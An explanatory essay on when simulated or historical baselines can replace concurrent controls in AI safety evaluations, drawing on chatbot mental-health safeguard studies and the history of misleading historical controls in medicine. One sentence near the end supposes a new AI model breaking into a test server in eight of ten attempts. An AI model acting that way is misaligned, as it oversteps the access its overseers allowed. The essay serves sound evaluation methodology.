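# When simulated baselines can stand in for real ones in AI safety evaluations

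## What is a baseline, and what does it mean to simulate one?

In AI evaluations, a baseline is the reference result against which evaluators compare a system or a safeguard. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to make harm less likely, such as extra training or a filter on replies. Suppose 2% of the distressed people who talk to a chatbot with a safeguard come to harm. The safeguard may have helped a great deal or not at all, depending on what the figure would have been without it. Evaluators can rarely observe that figure, so they estimate it from older data, from another population, or, increasingly, from a simulation in which a language model plays the distressed user.

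In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how the update affected replies in conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or similar symptoms. In real use, replies that fell short of the company's standards were 65% less frequent than with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found a 39% reduction relative to GPT-4o, an older model. On a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader passed 27% of the August model's replies and 92% of the new model's, an 89% reduction in failures. The reported reduction therefore depends on the baseline and on the conversations used. Most people would want to know how many bad replies the update prevented for those using ChatGPT at the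 time, and the 65% figure comes closest to measuring that. Even that figure requires an assumption about what replies those people would have received without the update.

### The outcome nobody observes

If a distressed person wrote to the updated model one evening in October, the counterfactual is what would have happened to that person that evening had the old model answered. If Y₁(u) is the outcome for person u with the safeguard and Y₀(u) is the outcome without it, the safeguard's effect on that person is Y₁(u) − Y₀(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, because the evening can't be repeated with the other model once they have read one reply. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."

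Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things stay the same. If you flick a light switch on and then off, you will believe you have seen both outcomes for the same room. That is true only if the lamp behaves the same way whenever you look and having just been on doesn't affect it. Nobody can strictly test these assumptions, but they are reasonable for lamps and laboratory equipment. They aren't reasonable for a person in a crisis, whose state next week depends partly on this week's conversation.

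The other way gives up on the individual and asks about the average:

average effect = E(Y₁ − Y₀) = E(Y₁) − E(Y₀)

The right-hand side contains only averages, so one group of users can get the safeguard and supply E(Y₁) while another keeps the old model and supplies E(Y₀). This works if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects the outcome, and random assignment is the best way to make them so. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, describes a concurrent control group as one that comes from the same population as the treated group and goes through the same trial over the same period. It adds that randomization avoids systematic differences between the groups in both known and unknown variables. The unknown variables are the main reason to randomize, because an evaluator can match two groups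 on age and past use of the chatbot but not on something nobody recorded, such as a bereavement.

Such a trial is not always feasible, partly because of the number of users it needs. Suppose that 3% of distressed users come to harm without a safeguard and 2% with it. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 3,800 distressed users in each group. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so finding 7,600 of them means screening about 11 million people, which OpenAI could do but a university group could not. The trial would also deny half of these users a protection that its designers expect to work. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests language models as counsellors, defends simulation on such grounds, since real-world experiments in mental health may themselves cause psychological harm. Before a model is released,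 there are also no users to assign to either group.

### Substitutes for a concurrent control

An external control is a comparison group from outside the study. It is a historical control if researchers observed it earlier than the treated group. If the treated group were this autumn's ChatGPT users, last spring's ChatGPT users could serve as a historical control, and this autumn's users of a rival chatbot could serve as an external control from the same period. The FDA accepts that a historical control may be adequate when the course of a disease is predictable, but holds that in most situations the course is not predictable. Many painful cases in medicine support that view.

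A simulated baseline is a reference result that comes wholly or partly from a model of the users, the environment or the untreated outcome. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "baseline" more narrowly, for reference points across studies, and calls the comparison group inside a study a "control condition". The broader sense of "baseline", any reference result, covers both.

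Most simulations in this field are of the user. A user simulator is a language model prompted or trained to play the human in a conversation with the AI under test. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), one language model plays 30 invented people, with and without delusions, in 16-turn conversations where their distress follows one of three courses. The tested chatbot has either a minimal instruction, which is the baseline, or a standing safety instruction. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), researchers at Vals AI and Stanford University ran 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots, with and without an instruction about teenage users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses simulated patients to stress-test chatbots and describes these patients as "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". According to Axios' *Study* (2026), an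 article on chatbots and suicide risk, the nonprofit Transluce worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to make its simulated conversations more like real ones.

An environment needs simulating when the AI acts as well as talks. A coding agent reads files and runs commands, and replaying an old session on live systems would change them again. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding sessions while another model simulated the tool responses, using the state of the code at the time and a database of earlier tool calls. When a judge model had to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated sessions, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

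An evaluator can also simulate the untreated outcome directly, without simulating a conversation. The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* treats the counterfactual as missing data. In its example, a patient named Joyce lives four more years on the standard treatment, and nobody learns that the new surgery would have killed her after one. At least half of the information is always missing in this way. An evaluator could fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, for instance by fitting a statistical model to earlier users and estimating how many current users would have come to harm without the safeguard. The evaluator would then be comparing a real result with a modelled one.

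### Two errors in one difference

Let μ₁ be the true average outcome with the safeguard and μ₀ the true average without it, for the people the claim is about. Each measured average is the true one plus an error: m₁ = μ₁ + e₁ and m₀ = μ₀ + e₀. Subtracting gives

estimated effect = m₁ − m₀ = (μ₁ − μ₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

The error of the estimate is e₁ − e₀, where e₁ is the error in the treatment arm and e₀ is the error in the baseline arm. In a large randomized trial with good measurement, both are small. If only the baseline is simulated, e₁ stays small, but all of e₀ carries over into the estimate. If both arms are simulated, the errors cancel only to the extent that they are equal.

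In a hypothetical case, 2% of real users with the safeguard have a harmful outcome. A concurrent control group would have shown 3%, but the evaluator didn't run one and instead used a simulation, which estimates the baseline at 5%. The safeguard therefore appears to prevent 3 harmful outcomes per 100 users, but it actually prevents 1. The table also shows the result if the evaluator simulates both groups.

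| Hypothetical case | With safeguard | Baseline | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms real (the truth) | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Only the baseline simulated, 2 points too high | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Both simulated, each 2 points too high | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| Both simulated, 0.5 and 2 points too high | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| Both simulated, 3 and 2 points too high | 5% | 5% | none |

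In the third case, both simulated rates are wrong, but the estimated effect is right. In the last case, a safeguard that works looks useless. A simulated baseline can also be too low. If the simulation had put the baseline at 1.5% and the real arm had stayed the same, the safeguard would have seemed to do harm.

Simulating more conversations does not correct this kind of error. With 50,000 independent simulated conversations, the 95% confidence interval around the 5% baseline would run from about 4.8% to 5.2%, which is still far from the true 3%. The interval measures only the uncertainty about the simulation's own rate.

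Whether a simulated effect equals the real one also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the real rates in the two arms are 3% and 2%, and the simulated rates are both 2 points too high, at 5% and 4%, the difference is still 1 point, but the relative reduction shrinks from a third to a fifth. If the simulator instead doubles both rates, to 6% and 4%, the relative reduction is still a third, but the difference grows to 2 points. Someone estimating how many people a safeguard will protect needs the difference to be right, so a simulation that gets only the ratio right will give them the wrong number.

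OpenAI applied this logic in the GPT-5.6 card, using deployment simulation, which replays the openings of past real conversations and has a new model write the next reply. Here the conversations were with GPT-5.5, and the new model was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own last answers, and used these as the baseline instead of the originals "to remove the role of confounders in our pipeline". Disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%, or by roughly 40%.

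The company then checked one of the two errors. Across categories of disallowed content, simulated GPT-5.5 rates differed from real GPT-5.5 rates by a median factor of 1.2. It couldn't do the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no real users yet. The 40% reduction is correct if both simulated rates are off by a factor of 1.2 in the same direction, but if they are off in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as small as 14% or as large as 58%.

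Giving both arms the same simulated user helps make their errors equal, but does not guarantee it. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) used user messages that were all written in advance, so every model answered the same words and no difference between models could come from the user. But this also meant that the user never reacted to the replies. In one conversation, the user kept asking for help with a trip that the model had already declined to help plan. Real people might leave after a cold reply or confide more after a warm one, so if a safeguard changes the warmth of replies, the script leaves out more of these reactions in one arm than in the other.

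A reactive simulator can also distort the comparison. In *SAFE-Teen*, without the teen-aware instruction, failures to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer. If simulated teenagers push back more often than real ones do, the baseline failure rate will be too high. If the instruction also reduces the effect of pushback, the failure rate with the instruction will be inflated less, and the instruction will look more effective than it is. This problem seems to be general, because a safeguard is meant to change how a model responds to certain behaviour. A simulator that gets the frequency of that behaviour wrong will therefore tend to err by different amounts with and without the safeguard. Researchers have measured how far simulated users depart from real ones, and the results vary.

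### Drift, selection and confounding

Real data from the wrong time or the wrong people also produces errors, and the same formula governs them.

Temporal drift is change over time in people, tools, practice or measurement that alters the baseline. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that participants who repeat a study six months later are more familiar with language models and perform differently. Another noticed that "the same exact model" had begun to refuse more requests after an update that the researchers could not see. OpenAI warns that its October figures may change as its measurement methods mature and its users' behaviour shifts. Part of the 65% could therefore reflect a change in what users wrote between August and October.

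Selection bias arises when the people or tasks observed differ systematically from those the claim is about. The jump from 27% to 92% is an example. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built that test around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A model's replies vary between runs, so some recorded failures are bad luck, and even an equally safe new model would probably do better on those cases than the old one did. OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The same bias affects a comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where two earlier models refuse fewer harmful requests on a set of adversarial prompts. OpenAI says this is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

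Anthropic published two comparisons of the same pair of models that show how large the difference can be. In multi-turn test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of scenarios and its successor, Opus 4.5, in 86%, a gain of 30 points. Anthropic also had both models continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun and sometimes handled badly. In these, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 91% of the time, a gain of 55 points. Anthropic says this harder test measures recovery from a bad start, not how likely Claude is to respond well from the beginning. A reader who took the 55 points as the improvement ordinary users would notice would be making the selection error.

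Confounding arises when something other than the intervention affects the outcome and differs between the groups. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would route conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which follows safety guidelines more consistently. If an analyst later compared how often users of each model came to harm, the reasoning model might well look worse because the router had sent it the people who were already most at risk. Under random assignment, a user's distress would no longer affect which model they got. Replaying the same conversation openings through both models would also solve this problem, but it would show only what each model writes next, not what the person then does.

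## How have historical and external controls misled medicine?

For much of the twentieth century, doctors judged new treatments by comparing their patients with earlier ones. Researchers later ran randomized trials of some of the same treatments, so we can check how good those comparisons were. *Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) examined six therapies tested both ways. The therapy appeared better than the control in 44 of the 56 trials with historical controls (79%), but in only 10 of the 50 randomized trials (20%).

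The treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial. Most of the gap came from the control groups, which did worse in the historical trials. In the notation used earlier, e₁ was small and e₀ was large. Where the data allowed adjustment for prognostic factors (characteristics such as age that predict how a patient will do), it made little difference.

Part of the gap between 79% and 20% may also arise because many randomized trials of that period were too small to detect a worthwhile benefit. Chalmers (1981) reports in *The Clinical Trial* that only 14 of 71 trials with negative results had enough patients to rule out a 25% improvement. But a small trial is as likely to make its control group look too healthy as too sick, so small trial size can't explain why the historical controls did worse.

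One of the six therapies was stilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Five trials with simultaneous controls had found it ineffective. According to Chalmers, doctors believed the poorly controlled trials instead, and hundreds of thousands of pregnant women a year took the drug for at least another decade. Its use ended only after researchers described vaginal cancers in the daughters of women who had taken it.

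Controls can also mislead when doctors have some say in who joins which group. Chalmers and colleagues (1983), in *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials*, sorted 145 papers on heart-attack treatments by how patients were assigned to groups. In 57 papers, assignment was random and the recruiting doctor could not know the next assignment. In 45, assignment was random but the doctor may have known. In the remaining 43, the investigators chose the controls by some nonrandom method. Death rates differed significantly between treated and control patients in 8.8% of the blinded studies, 24.4% of the possibly unblinded ones and 58.1% of the nonrandomized ones. If none of the treatments had any effect, about 5% of studies would still show such a difference by chance, which is not far below the figure for the blinded studies.

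The groups often differed before treatment began. At least one prognostic factor was significantly out of balance in 14.0% of the blinded studies, 26.7% of the possibly unblinded ones and 58.1% of the nonrandomized ones. A doctor who knows the next patient will get the new drug can judge a frail patient unsuitable for the trial, perhaps without noticing why. The three sets of papers may also have differed in other ways, such as the treatments they tested, so the method of assignment may not explain the whole gap.

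The bias can also make a treatment look less effective than it is. Kunz and Oxman (1998), in *The unpredictability paradox*, reviewed eight comparisons of randomized and nonrandomized trials of the same intervention. The nonrandomized trials gave larger effects in five comparisons, smaller effects in two and about the same effect in one. Their estimates ranged from 76% below the randomized ones to 160% above. In one of the two comparisons with smaller effects, the patients who received the treatment outside randomized trials had a worse prognosis to begin with.

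Selective publication could explain the pattern if journals published randomized trials whatever their result but historical comparisons mainly when they were positive. Kunz and Oxman considered this but knew of no evidence for it, and randomized trials too are more likely to be published when their results are significant. Critics of a later update, which found no significant difference on average, objected that no evidence could refute a theory of unpredictable bias. But the theory is testable, because it implies that substitute baselines will be off by more than chance allows, in both directions. Cancer researchers have measured those errors directly.

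### Drift in care and diagnosis

*A comparison of randomized concurrent control groups with matched historical control groups* (Diehl and Perry, 1986) matched control groups from randomized cancer trials with earlier groups who had the same disease at the same stage and a similar length of follow-up. If matching worked, survival in the two should have been close. In 18 of the 43 pairs (42%), survival or relapse-free survival differed by more than 10 percentage points, and in 21% of pairs it differed by more than 20. The randomized controls did better in 17 of those 18 pairs.

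Childhood cancer trials show the same tendency in a milder form. Researchers planning a randomized trial have to predict how its control group will do, usually from earlier patients' results. Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) checked 47 such predictions in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*. The control group did better than predicted in 34 cases, worse in 12 and exactly as predicted in one. New treatments had a median advantage of 2.0 points over the real control groups, but it would have been 6.5 points over the predicted ones.

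On average, the control groups did 3.8 points better than predicted, but an analyst could not correct a historical comparison by subtracting 3.8, because individual predictions ranged from 23 points too optimistic to 34 points too pessimistic. Six control groups did at least 10 points worse than predicted.

Past patients tend to do worse than current ones, partly because care improves and partly because the patients themselves change. A comparison of lung-cancer trials, summarized by Stanford Health Care, found that people who joined after 1990 were fitter than those who joined in the 1980s and less likely to have lost much weight. They were also more likely to have stage IIIB disease than the more advanced stage IV, and to receive the drug cisplatin. All of these differences would have favored a new treatment tested in the 1990s against controls from the 1980s.

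### Who gets the new treatment

Even when patients and their care haven't changed over time, doctors don't choose patients at random for new treatments. In James Lind Library's *The seeds of iconoclasm*, the physician David Sackett recalls that patients who refilled their prescriptions on time seemed to improve whether or not there was good evidence for the drug. They were also less likely to smoke, drink heavily or be overweight. His senior colleagues often picked these patients as good candidates for untested treatments. A treatment given to them would look good compared with almost any ordinary group of past patients.

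Selection of fitter patients makes a treatment look too good. Confounding by indication, in which the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome, can bias results in either direction. Surgeons used to treat bleeding veins in the gullet with a shunt, which carries blood around the liver to lower the pressure. In one early series, 10 of 62 patients (16%) died after a planned operation and 10 of 14 (71%) after an urgent one. The urgent patients were bleeding when they reached the operating table, after attempts to stop it had failed or worked only briefly. If a surgeon compared her planned operations with a predecessor's urgent ones, her results would look much better than the predecessor's, and comparing her urgent operations with the predecessor's planned ones would make them look much worse.

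A treatment that takes time to arrange can look more effective than it is. Leukaemia patients often wait for a transplant of donor cells, and some relapse or die before it happens. *Interpreting outcome data in hematopoietic cell transplantation for leukemia* points out that these patients never enter the transplant group, which can artificially improve its results. Suppose 100 patients are due to have a transplant that has no effect. Twenty die during the wait, and 40 of the remaining 80 die later in the same year, so the death rate among those who had the transplant is 50%. In a comparison group of 100 identical patients who were never due to have one, 60 die, so the transplant appears to save 10 lives per 100.

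Comparisons of transplant patients with patients who had no transplant can suffer from immortal time bias, because patients who die waiting for a transplant never enter the transplant group. Researchers can avoid this by measuring survival from the decision to transplant and including those who die waiting, but transplant records often begin on the day of the operation. *Comparison of Allogeneic Stem Cell Transplantation and Non-Transplant Approaches in Elderly Patients*, which deals with a group of bone marrow disorders, argues that without death rates before transplant, any statistical method rests on assumptions that nobody can verify.

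### How doctors measure the outcome

Observers' errors can make the records of two groups of patients differ even when their outcomes are the same. Chalmers cites a finding that two skilled radiologists reading the same X-ray disagreed about 15% of the time, and that a single radiologist rereading it months later disagreed with himself almost as often. Expectations then push these errors in one direction. When a heart beats fast and irregularly, many beats are too weak to feel at the wrist, so an observer may count about 200 beats a minute through a stethoscope and about 100 at the wrist. According to Chalmers, the gap between the two counts is about half as large if observers listen to the heart first, because they then expect a fast pulse.

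In a historical comparison, different people usually recorded the two groups' outcomes, and those who assessed the new patients knew the treatment was new. These differences have little effect on recorded deaths but can greatly affect recorded relapses. A clinic that scans patients every three months will record a relapse sooner than one that waits for symptoms, even if the tumours grow at the same rate.

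### Stage migration

Better scans can also make survival seem to improve at every stage of a disease, even when no patient lives longer. *The Will Rogers phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) compared lung-cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later group, both overall and within each of the three main stages. But the later patients had undergone many scans that did not exist in the 1950s.

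The new scans found small metastases, tumours that had spread from the original one. Patients whose metastases would once have gone unnoticed were now classed at a more advanced stage. They were sicker than the other patients in their old stage but healthier than those in their new one, so average survival rose in both stages. The name comes from a joke by the comedian Will Rogers that people who left Oklahoma for California in the Depression raised the average intelligence of both states.

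Twelve invented patients are enough to show how it works. The numbers are months of survival.

| Stage | Old scans | Average | New scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 60, 54, 48, 30 | 48 | 60, 54, 48 | 54 |
| II | 26, 22, 18, 10 | 19 | 30, 26, 22, 18 | 24 |
| III | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 |
| All patients | | 24 | | 24 |

The new scans move the patient who lives 30 months from stage I to stage II, and the one who lives 10 months from stage II to stage III. Survival improves in every stage, although no patient lives any longer. If doctors now gave all stage II patients a worthless drug and compared them with stage II patients from the past, the drug would seem to add five months. Matching the groups by stage would cause this error, because "stage II" no longer describes the same kind of patient.

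Pooling all the stages removes this error, since the average for all twelve is 24 months either way. It does not remove the "zero-time shift", another error that Feinstein and colleagues found in the same data. If scans detect a cancer three months earlier, the patient survives three months longer after diagnosis even if she dies on the same day. When Feinstein and colleagues classified patients by their symptoms, which new scanners don't change, the two groups had similar survival.

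The problem remains a concern in lung cancer. Flores, Patel and colleagues (2021) warn in *Association of stage shift and population mortality among patients* that a shift towards earlier stages at diagnosis could substantially confound evaluations of newer treatments. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake after improving its distress detector. If the new detector moved the most worrying "mild" conversations into the "severe" category, the rate of harm could fall in both categories even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

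### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

Several of these errors occurred together in the treatment of breast cancer in the 1990s. Oncologists hoped that very high doses of chemotherapy would kill tumours that ordinary doses left behind. Such doses also destroy the bone marrow, so doctors collected some of the patient's marrow or stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards.

In *High-dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow support as consolidation after standard-dose adjuvant*, Peters, Ross and colleagues (1993) tried this in women whose cancer had reached ten or more lymph nodes. At two and a half years, event-free survival (here, survival without a relapse) was 72%, compared with 38% to 52% among similar patients in three other trials of ordinary chemotherapy. The treatment killed 12% of the women. Peters and colleagues did not treat the comparison as conclusive, and a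 randomized trial had already begun.

Many doctors and patients did not wait for its results. According to *High-dose chemotherapy with autologous hematopoietic stem-cell support for breast cancer* (1997), use of the procedure for breast cancer in North America rose sixfold between 1989 and 1995. CancerNetwork's *Survey Builds Case for Transplants in Breast Ca* reported that Peters himself presented a survey of 42 American transplant centres as evidence of the procedure's advantages before any controlled results were available.

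The popularity of the treatment then made it harder to find out whether it worked. Researchers expected to enrol about 1,000 women in two randomized studies within three years, but it took seven. Women had reason to avoid the trials, according to Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation* (2016). To join one, a woman had to sign a form stating that there was no evidence that transplants were better than standard therapy, while outside the trial an enthusiastic doctor might tell her that a transplant could save her life. By the end of the decade, more than 20,000 American women had received the treatment, according to *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, an essay by a patient advocate. CancerNetwork puts the number of women treated unnecessarily at some 30,000.

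Historical controls were only partly to blame. Randomization does not protect against fabricated results, and the first randomized trial to support transplants for advanced breast cancer, by the South African oncologist Werner Bezwoda, was fraudulent, as CancerNetwork reported after an audit.

The randomized trials did not show that transplants helped women live longer. Stadtmauer and colleagues reported in *Conventional-dose chemotherapy compared with high-dose chemotherapy plus autologous hematopoietic stem-cell transplantation* (2000) that 32% of women with metastatic breast cancer were alive three years after a transplant, compared with 38% after conventional chemotherapy, a difference that chance could explain. Berry, Ueno and colleagues pooled six trials with 866 women in *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2011).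 Median survival was 2.16 years with high doses and 2.02 years without, and this difference was not significant either.

*Prospective, randomized comparison of high-dose chemotherapy* (Peters, Rosner and colleagues, 2005) reported the randomized trial of the 1993 regimen, which included 785 women. At five years, 61% of the transplant group and 58% of the control group were event-free. Overall survival was 71% in both groups. Thirty-three women in the transplant group died of the high-dose treatment, and no one in the control group died of theirs.

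An earlier analysis of the same trial shows that the error in the 1993 comparison lay in its controls. At a median follow-up of about three years, event-free survival was 68% with a transplant and 64% without, according to CancerNetwork. The 68% is close to the 72% reported in 1993, so the early study's result for treated women was about right. But the 64% is far higher than the 38% to 52% for the women they were compared with in 1993. Peters also says in Oncology NEWS International's *High- vs Intermediate-Dose Chemotherapy in Stage II/IIIa Breast Cancer* that the high-dose results matched the pilot studies, while the control results were better than those of earlier standard-dose studies.

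He took this as a sign that both treatments might have been better than standard care. The controls had received intermediate doses of the same drugs, so the trial could not rule that out. James Ingle of the Mayo Clinic, who discussed the results at the same meeting, replied that only another randomized trial could show how either treatment compared with standard chemotherapy.

High doses probably had a much smaller effect than the early study suggested. *High-dose chemotherapy with autologous stem-cell support as adjuvant therapy in breast cancer* (2011) combined 15 randomized trials, which together included 6,210 women whose cancer had not spread to distant organs. High doses cut the rate of relapse or death by 13% and had no significant effect on overall survival. If the ratio between the two groups' rates stayed constant over time, the 1993 figures would imply a cut of 50% to 66%.

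It is harder to say how much each mechanism contributed. CancerNetwork notes that the randomized trial admitted women only after bone marrow biopsies on both sides of the body. Earlier trials that searched less thoroughly for hidden cancer would have included women this trial excluded, which is another form of stage migration. The 1993 figures also covered only 85 of the 102 registered women. In metastatic disease, selection clearly played a part. Relias Media's *Benefits of High-Dose Chemotherapy in Women with Metastatic Breast Cancer* describes research that applied the transplant centres' entry criteria to women on conventional chemotherapy. Once the comparison included only women who met those criteria, the apparent advantage of transplants shrank.

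### The case for historical controls

In 1974 the statistician Edmund Gehan and the oncologist Emil Freireich defended historical controls in *Non-Randomized Controls in Cancer Clinical Trials*. They argued that such controls had helped researchers identify many active cancer drugs. They thought historical controls were most useful when researchers expect a large difference, or when a new therapy would be of interest only if it were much better than the standard one. Chalmers found that 22% of the treatment trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974 used historical controls, and that none of those published in 1979 did.

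The main practical attraction is that a historical control saves patients. If σ² is the variance of the outcome from one patient to the next, a randomized trial with n patients in each group estimates the effect with variance

σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n

If the baseline is already known exactly, a study of m treated patients estimates the treatment effect with variance σ²/m. A randomized trial with n patients in each group has variance 2σ²/n, so the two are equally precise when m = n/2. To match a randomized trial of 400 patients, 200 in each group, a study with historical controls needs only 100, and all of them get the new treatment.

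But the baseline is never known exactly. If historical baselines typically miss by an amount τ, the variance becomes σ²/m + τ², and recruiting more patients does not reduce τ². The misses that Moroz and colleagues report imply a τ of roughly 10 percentage points, after allowing for chance variation in the trials. A randomized trial with 50 patients in each group is also accurate to about 10 points when about half of patients reach the outcome. On these figures, a historical comparison with thousands of treated patients would be no more accurate than a randomized trial of 100.

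Even if these baselines were only planning assumptions, carefully matched controls can mislead too. *Need for Randomized Clinical Trials*, a letter by Talbot, Yates and colleagues replying to Gehan and Freireich, rejected the belief that a group with similar prognostic features from another time or place makes concurrent controls unnecessary. Later evidence mostly supports the letter. Diehl and Perry matched their groups for disease and stage, but two in five were still off by more than 10 points. Sacks and colleagues found that adjustment barely helped. Matching can account only for what earlier doctors recorded, and stage migration shows that even a recorded category can change its meaning.

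Gehan and Freireich had a stronger case for large effects. Nobody needed a randomized trial to see that insulin and penicillin saved lives, as Kunz and Oxman acknowledge. Advanced tumours also rarely shrink without treatment, so a drug that shrinks many of them clearly has an effect, whoever the patients are. But the effect has to be large compared with the likely error in the baseline. The 1993 breast cancer comparison showed a gain of 20 to 34 points, which most oncologists would call large, yet Diehl and Perry found that one in five matched baselines was off by more than 20 points.

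One external comparison of transplants for breast cancer did get the answer right. Berry and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that compared 441 women from a transplant registry with 635 similar women from four trials of standard chemotherapy for metastatic disease. According to Duke Health, the analysis showed no benefit from transplants after adjustment for characteristics such as age and where the cancer had spread. The randomized trials agreed. The analysts could compare women with similar prospects because they had data on each patient instead of a published average. Gehan and Freireich's critics had shown that nobody could count on such agreement, not that it was impossible. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed conditions that a historical group should meet before anyone relies on it, and drug regulators have since written their own rules.

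## When do external controls hold up?

Pocock wanted to keep randomized controls but use fewer of them, adding patients from the control group of an earlier trial. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) lists the six conditions he set for such a group. The table pairs each condition with the error it guards against and its closest counterpart in an AI evaluation.

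| Pocock's condition | Error it blocks | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier group received the same, precisely defined standard treatment | Confounding by other differences in care | The same baseline system, with the same model version, instructions, tools and time limit |
| It came from a recent study with the same eligibility rules | Temporal drift and selection bias | A recent run of the same task version, with the same rules on which users can take part |
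| Both studies evaluated the treatment in the same way | Differences in measurement, such as stage migration | The same grader and scoring rules |
| Important patient characteristics had a similar distribution | Selection bias among people who all meet the entry rules | The same mix of users and of easy and hard tasks |
| The same organization ran both studies, with largely the same investigators | Unrecorded differences in how staff choose, treat and assess patients | The same evaluation team and test software |
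| Nothing else suggests that the results would differ | Any other bias that someone could have noticed | No leaked test questions, and no sign that only one model recognized the test |

Two control groups can share a label and still fail the condition on treatment. Hatswell and colleagues cite trials of two drugs for a disorder in which patients have too few platelets. The control groups were labelled "placebo", but the trials differed in which other medicines patients could take, so one placebo group could not simply replace the other. "No AI" groups can differ in similar ways. One study might give participants a search engine and a week, while another gives them a textbook and an afternoon.

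Two studies with the same entry rules can still enroll different mixes of people. Suppose two studies of a chatbot both admit any adult in distress. Without a safeguard, 1% of mildly distressed users and 11% of severely distressed users come to harm. If 10% of users in the old study were severely distressed, its baseline is 2%. If 30% of users in the new study are severely distressed, the right baseline is 4%, even though the risk at each level of distress is the same. An evaluator who knows how distressed each user in the old study was can reweight those users to match the new mix and get the 4% baseline.

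*Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026), a framework for using external data in trials, recommends applying the new trial's entry rules to the old records before comparing any outcomes. It warns that a mismatch may be impossible to fix if the records lack a variable that the rules need. For instance, if old chat logs don't show which users were under 18, an evaluator can't remove the minors.

*Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021) applied Pocock's conditions to control groups from electronic health records. Such records can miss even deaths, capturing from 30% to 90% of them. AI evaluators often have an advantage because, if they kept the old transcripts, they can have the current grader score old and new ones together without indicating which are which.

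Harton and colleagues note that health records can never meet the condition that the controls come from the same investigators. A score copied from another laboratory's report doesn't meet it either. One team may be better at prompting a model than another, or may allow it more attempts, and readers may not be able to see either difference in a published score.

Pocock illustrated the last condition with the speed of recruitment. If patients join the new trial much faster than they joined the old one, the earlier investigators may have been less enthusiastic and chosen their patients differently.

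Hatswell and colleagues say that historical data only occasionally meet all six conditions exactly, and they prefer to ask how large each difference is. They examined a comparison involving cetuximab, a drug for bowel cancer. Its main trial compared the drug alone with the drug plus chemotherapy in 329 patients at 11 centres, so it couldn't show how either compared with standard care. Other researchers later found records of 66 patients who had received standard care at the three largest centres, but didn't publish these patients' characteristics. They also had data only on survival, while the trial's main outcome was how many tumours responded.

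External controls can mislead even when they closely match the treated group. Testing Treatments' *Comparing patients given treatments today with apparently similar patients given other treatments* describes 19 cases in which similar patients with advanced lung cancer received the same treatment at different times. Death rates in the later groups ranged from 24% lower to 46% higher than in the earlier groups.

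If the developer still has the old model, an AI evaluator can turn a historical control into a concurrent one by running the old model again, on the same tasks and with the same grader as the new model. This doesn't work for studies of people, because the earlier participants have since had months of practice with AI.

### When regulators accept them

In the international guideline ICH E10, the FDA restricts external controls to cases where the treatment has a dramatic effect and the disease's usual course is highly predictable. The outcome should also be objective, and researchers should understand how patients' characteristics affect it. If the untreated course is predictable, the baseline error e₀ is small. An objective outcome leaves observers little room to score the two groups differently. A dramatic effect will still be visible after a generous allowance for the remaining errors.

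An external control is enough to show that general anaesthesia works, since a patient who loses consciousness soon after the injection would not have done so anyway. Some AI evaluations are nearly as clear. If no earlier model broke into a test server and a new model does so in eight of ten attempts under the same conditions, a concurrent control isn't needed to show that the capability has grown. External controls are much less suitable for testing a safeguard that might reduce harm among distressed users from 3% to 2%, because the effect is small, the untreated rate is uncertain, and people may disagree about what counts as harm.

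The FDA warns that external controls have led to wrong conclusions even in favourable cases, so it expects larger differences and stricter statistical significance than in a concurrently controlled trial. One reason is that patients in historical control groups tend to do worse than those in randomized control groups, as Sacks and colleagues found in 1982.

E10 also describes a way to add randomization later. Everyone first receives the treatment, and researchers then randomly assign those who seem to benefit either to continue or to switch to a placebo. Patients who get worse can leave the placebo group at once. A developer could similarly apply a filter of doubtful value to all users and later remove it for a random few.

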